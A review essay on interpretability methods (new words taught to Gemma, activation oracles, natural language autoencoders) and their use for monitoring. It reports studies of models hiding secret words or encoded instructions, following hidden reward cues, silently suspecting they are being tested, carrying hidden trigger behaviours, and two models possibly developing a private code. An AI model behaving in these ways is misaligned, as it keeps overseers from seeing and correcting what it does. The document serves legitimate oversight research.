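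The bias matters most when researchers use the scores to decide which features to study. If they keep only features with good labels, they will discard unnamed concepts along with noise, and may then conclude that the model uses the same concepts as people. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) raises the possibility that some features correspond to abnormal behaviour that the automatic labels never capture. There is no general reason to expect people to already have a word for everything that helps a model predict text.

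The field's terminology has a similar bias. Barez and colleagues define concepts to include unnamed ones, but they reserve the word "feature" for representations of concepts that people can interpret. In their November 2026 survey, they acknowledge that most research concentrates on these interpretable concepts. They write that finding and describing concepts that matter to a model's computation but do not fit human categories "remains underexplored".

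## New words and machine-written descriptions for concepts without names

Because existing vocabulary is limited, some researchers invent new words, and others train models to write descriptions of activations that are much longer than labels.

### The argument for new words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines divide the world into concepts differently. Some concepts belong only to people, others only to machines, and even those that both seem to share may differ. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern on the board that people still do not understand.

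They therefore treat understanding and controlling a model as problems of communication. When people keep needing to refer to something that has no name, they make up a word, or neologism, such as "doomscrolling". A neologism could name a machine's concept that people want to learn, or a human concept that they want a machine to follow.

A new word has to be at a useful level of abstraction. A word for the exact position of the chairs around someone's table would almost never be useful again, and "thing" covers so much that it conveys very little. Hewitt and colleagues see the same two extremes in AI research, where the complete arithmetic of a network is too detailed for anyone to understand and tests of its outputs are too coarse to predict much about its future behaviour.

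A new word may also make researchers more careful. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron that indicated fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give this machine concept its own name, such as "sentiment-M", as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

### Whether new words are necessary

Larger models have come to share more human concepts, so the conceptual gap between people and machines might close by itself. Hewitt and colleagues argue that machines that outperform people will widen it again. But a machine can outperform people without using unfamiliar concepts. Stockfish 8 relied on concepts its programmers had built in, and beat people largely by searching far more positions.

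Long phrases might also work in place of new words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that an ordinary description may exist for any concept, but think it would often be too cumbersome. If people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one, they would struggle to form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but Hewitt and colleagues also concede that existing words may be enough for understanding, contrary to the paper's title.

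People can also use a word without understanding it, as Hewitt and colleagues point out. Their answer draws on psychologist Lev Vygotsky's interest in what learners can do with help but not yet alone. A good neologism, they argue, should refer to a concept within this range, and chess champions were suitable pupils for AlphaZero because more of its ideas were within their range. This makes the proposal more realistic but also more modest, since a new word for a concept too far from anything people know only gives them a way to refer to it.

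Some researchers would rather have a complete map of a network's parts than a new vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that such maps are feasible for large models, or that they would be enough. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* but still do not meaningfully understand the system.

### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. Their method has four steps:

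1. Add a new word to the model's vocabulary. Like every other word, it needs an embedding, the list of numbers that stands for it inside the model. The new embedding starts as a copy of the one for an unrelated word, such as "single".
2. Freeze all the model's other parameters.
3. Collect questions that each have two answers, one that shows the concept and one that is typical of the model. Add "Give me a ___ answer" to each question, with the new word in the gap.
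4. Adjust the embedding until the model prefers the answers that show the concept.

For the last step, let $r(y)$ be the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer $y$ has become since training began. If $y_c$ is the answer that shows the concept and $y_r$ is the typical one, training reduces

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y_c)-r(y_r)]\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(\beta\,r(y_c)\big)$$

Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in probability. The printed formula has a plus sign where the standard method it builds on has a minus, probably by mistake. The first term rewards a growing preference for $y_c$ over $y_r$. Alone, it would allow training to make both answers less probable, as long as the probability of $y_r$ fell further. The second term discourages this by rewarding an increase in the probability of $y_c$.

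Only a few thousand numbers change in a model with about four billion. When the new word is absent, the model behaves exactly as before.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had already used a similar method to study how a model judges answers. They had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a new word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they used "not" to ask for the opposite. For a tiramisu recipe, the opposite of a good answer was a refusal, which Gemma often scores low. Training had never included the word "not", so the new word could combine with ordinary English at least to some extent.

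### Seven new words

In the larger study, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for each of seven simple concepts on 2,100 examples and tested it on 100 new questions. The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples each word closed. The last two columns give the same measure for Gemma's own descriptions of the words.

| Concept | Usual answers | Training examples | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
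|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 787 words | 90 words | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 0.3% of words | 9.0% of words | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 1.6 out of 10 | 8.5 out of 10 | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 1.3 out of 10 | 9.1 out of 10 | 95% | 76% | 44% |
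| Wrong answers | 1.3 out of 10 | 7.6 out of 10 | 103% | 127% | 24% |

Six of the seven words worked almost perfectly, but the word for long answers raised the average length only to about 1,040 words. Another test used five concepts that were more complicated, such as language related to islands. For four of them, the new words did about as well as a full description of the concept, or better.

People already have names for all these concepts, so the results are easy to check but provide little evidence about unnamed concepts. The closest to an unnamed concept was one the researchers called "likely". They trained the new word for it on answers that a stronger model, Gemini, rated as more probable than a reference answer, and nobody has a short description of what such answers have in common. Gemma produced likely answers 67 per cent of the time with the new word, compared with 28 per cent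 with five examples in its prompt instead.

The word "likely" may partly stand for brevity, because 63 per cent of the answers it produced also counted as short. When the researchers combined it with a word for answers containing more numbers, only 4 per cent of the answers were short, and the success rate for "likely" fell to 24 per cent. That was still higher than the 11 per cent achieved with examples in the prompt, so the word probably captured something besides length.

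### The model's own definitions

The training data paired each new word with answers but never included a definition. Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma to define the words. For the word trained on wrong answers, Gemma described responses with "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", and in another reply compared them to "a digital shrug".

To check the definitions, the researchers used what they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with its definition and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. The long descriptions in the table came from twelve questions about each word, which Gemini condensed into a single instruction. On average, these descriptions closed 83 per cent of the gap, compared with 92 per cent for the new words.

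A description can pass this test without being accurate. The training examples for "wrong" were intentionally incorrect answers, but the long description specifies random words, strings of characters and incomplete sentences. A judge would score such answers as wrong too, and they closed 127 per cent of the gap. A true synonym should have matched the new word, which closed 103 per cent.

Gemini may also have inferred some of the meanings itself, because Gemma's replies to the twelve questions could show the behaviour as well as describe it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", which Gemma used more often in its replies. The same could be true of brevity or flattery. If so, the description depends less on what Gemma had learned about the word than it seems to.

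Single-word synonyms did much worse, and many seem to reflect the word that training started from. The new words for "like", flattery and wrong answers all started as "single", and Gemma's synonyms for them included "solitary", "unique" and "tiny". The new word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise".

Gemma suggested the strangest synonym, "lack", in an early experiment with single-sentence answers. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, the researchers at first took this as a failure. But when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." This was closer to the terse style of the training examples than its answers when asked directly for a single sentence.

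The same request cut the median length of Gemini's answers from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated but that has the expected effect on models. But Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so they may have learned the association from similar training. We would also need to know how often a randomly chosen word in the same place shortens the answer. For single-sentence answers, "text" closed 60 per cent of the gap and "record" closed none.

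It is unclear when a model's definitions can be trusted. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out when models can describe what they have learned, and that they may be worse at describing concepts that are less closely tied to particular words.

### Asking questions about activations

Neologism learning requires someone to first collect examples of a concept. Other researchers start from a neural network's activations and train a language model to describe them.

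Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a copy of a model to answer questions about the original's activations. They call the copy an activation oracle. Its prompt contains a few placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether a text is positive. At each placeholder, the researchers take an activation $v$ from the original model, scale it to the length of the oracle's own activation $h$, and add the two:

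$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The oracle learned from about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the instructions the original model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations it received.

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models with secrets that did not appear in the text. Other researchers had trained 20 models to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading activations. On another model, which followed encoded instructions without revealing them, the oracle's accuracy was 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method.

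These tasks were very different from the oracle's training, so the results suggest a fairly general ability to put activations into words. But nearly four out of five guesses at the secret word were wrong, and with an unfamiliar model nobody would know which guesses to believe. The oracle's own confidence may not help, since *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that some oracles' stated confidence gives almost no information about whether an answer is correct. The paper also cites a study in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

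An oracle's answer depends heavily on the question, because the oracle can use the question to guess. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained simple oracles whose scores shifted by up to 10 per cent when the researchers reworded a question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then swapping the two options and averaging the results, because an oracle may favour whichever option comes last.

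An oracle can also fail to mention a concept that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what an activation represents and what an oracle can put into words, and describes blind spots for particular concepts in oracles that were trained further. Newer designs give the oracle more input, such as the activations from every layer used in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026). This may reduce omissions, but an oracle still answers only the questions people think to ask.

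### Rebuilding an activation from text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. Their natural language autoencoder works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it has to pass each activation through ordinary text instead of a list of feature strengths. It consists of two language models:

1. The verbaliser receives a single activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
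2. The reconstructor receives only this text and produces a new activation $\hat{h}$.
3. A program measures the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat{h}$. The reconstructor's weights change to reduce it directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more probable if they led to smaller errors.

As with sparse autoencoders, the score is the explained variance,

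$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation.

Both parts begin as copies of the model under study, and at first the verbaliser writes nonsense. The researchers therefore give another Claude model passages of text, have it guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, and train the autoencoder on these guesses. After this warm-up, the autoencoder typically explains 30 to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning raises this to 60 to 80%.

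### What the score can establish

The text is the reconstructor's only source of information about a particular activation, so a score of 0.7 guarantees that the text contained enough information to recover 70 per cent of the variance. The remaining error limits what we can claim beyond that.

Suppose activations vary in two independent ways, with the topic of a text accounting for 70 per cent of the variance and the model's suspicion that it is being tested accounting for 30 per cent. If a description gives the topic exactly but omits the suspicion, the reconstructor can get the topic right and assume average suspicion, for a score of 0.7. A better reconstructor could not recover the suspicion, because the description doesn't include it. In a real model, some of the error may come from a poor reconstructor instead. The score doesn't show how much, or which part of the variation matters most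 to the model's behaviour.

A high score also does not guarantee that the words mean the same thing to the reconstructor as to a reader. The two models could develop a private code, since training rewards them only for accurate reconstruction. In some early runs without the warm-up, the text became garbled while the score kept rising.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information does not depend on the exact wording or order. Condensing a description into two or three sentences lowered the score much more, but condensing also removes ordinary content.

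But the descriptions are often false. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser wrote that the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real historical source that the text never mentioned. According to the 2026 post *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were correct in the version for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with only 28 per cent of claims about people or other entities and 24 per cent of claims about details.

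Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, which helps identify them. Deleting true claims also usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this pattern was too noisy to verify individual claims. Both checks covered only claims about the text, which people can read for themselves. There is no comparable record against which to check claims about what the model believes.

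### False descriptions that rebuild well

*how robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much the score depends on truthful descriptions. The researchers trained two autoencoders on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. One had the usual warm-up. For the other, they instructed Claude to write false statements about each passage. A newer Claude model then judged the final descriptions:

| Warm-up | Explained variance after warm-up | Explained variance at the end | Plausible claims after warm-up | Plausible claims at the end |
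|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended up with almost the same score, although one produced about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. In the autoencoder with the usual warm-up, reinforcement learning improved the reconstruction but made the claims less plausible.

This is probably because both autoencoders usually identified the last word of the passage correctly. Claude had tended to quote that word even when everything else it wrote was false. A third autoencoder, which learned to write only the paragraph about the end of the passage, scored 0.67, so much of the score may come from information anyone could get from the last word.

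The false claims may carry information too, if the reconstructor learns what kind of activation each one tends to go with. Like "lack", they would then have a consistent effect on a machine but mislead people. Paraphrasing would not reveal this, because the paraphrase would make the same false claim.

Reinforcement learning did remove statements that carried no information. In another warm-up, the researchers had Claude end every description with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared within the first 12 per cent of the reinforcement learning. It was the same for every activation, so it took space without helping the reconstructor.

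These experiments used one small model and relatively little data, and even the better autoencoder was much less accurate than Anthropic's version for Opus 4.6. But Anthropic's version scored lower, at 0.61. A high score is not enough to show that a description is true.

### Evidence from edited descriptions

Interventions provide better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". At the end of that line, the verbaliser's text suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's activations. When the added change was strong enough, the model stopped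 ending the poem with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

This worked only about half the time, and adding a mouse-related direction might itself have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids that problem. The prompt asked for an odd number, but hidden instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and the resulting change in activations made odd answers much more common. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the description seems to have captured something the model used to choose its answer. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and did not appear when the researchers ran the model through Anthropic's public service.

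The descriptions can also lead to discoveries that people can confirm independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the answer began, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

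Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if the description for any of those tokens mentioned a test. They counted more than 5 per cent of responses on ten of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. More realistic prompts tended to reduce the count. These figures are useful for comparing evaluations, but they do not measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested.

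All of these successes involve concepts with ordinary names, such as Russian, reward and test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information in activations may be "unverbalizable", such as the trigger of a hidden behaviour that developers have trained into a model. An unnamed concept might be easier to handle, since 500 tokens leave room for a long explanation. But the warm-up teaches the verbaliser to write in familiar terms, and a penalty during reinforcement learning keeps its language from changing too much. If it did use an old word in a new sense, a reader would probably think it was a mistake.

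### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly been trying to understand the full mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve AI safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

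According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activations into text is proving tractable. This translation is also more needed now because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from what it writes. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these translation tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

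The computation required is another obstacle. Reinforcement learning for an autoencoder on the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Describing every token in a 10,000-token conversation would require about five million tokens of text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical.

Descriptions can also be less precise for monitoring than for learning a new concept. A monitor can be useful if it detects that a model's computation relates to deception or a test, even when the details are wrong. Someone trying to learn an unfamiliar concept would need to know exactly which cases it covers, and current descriptions are most often wrong about such details.
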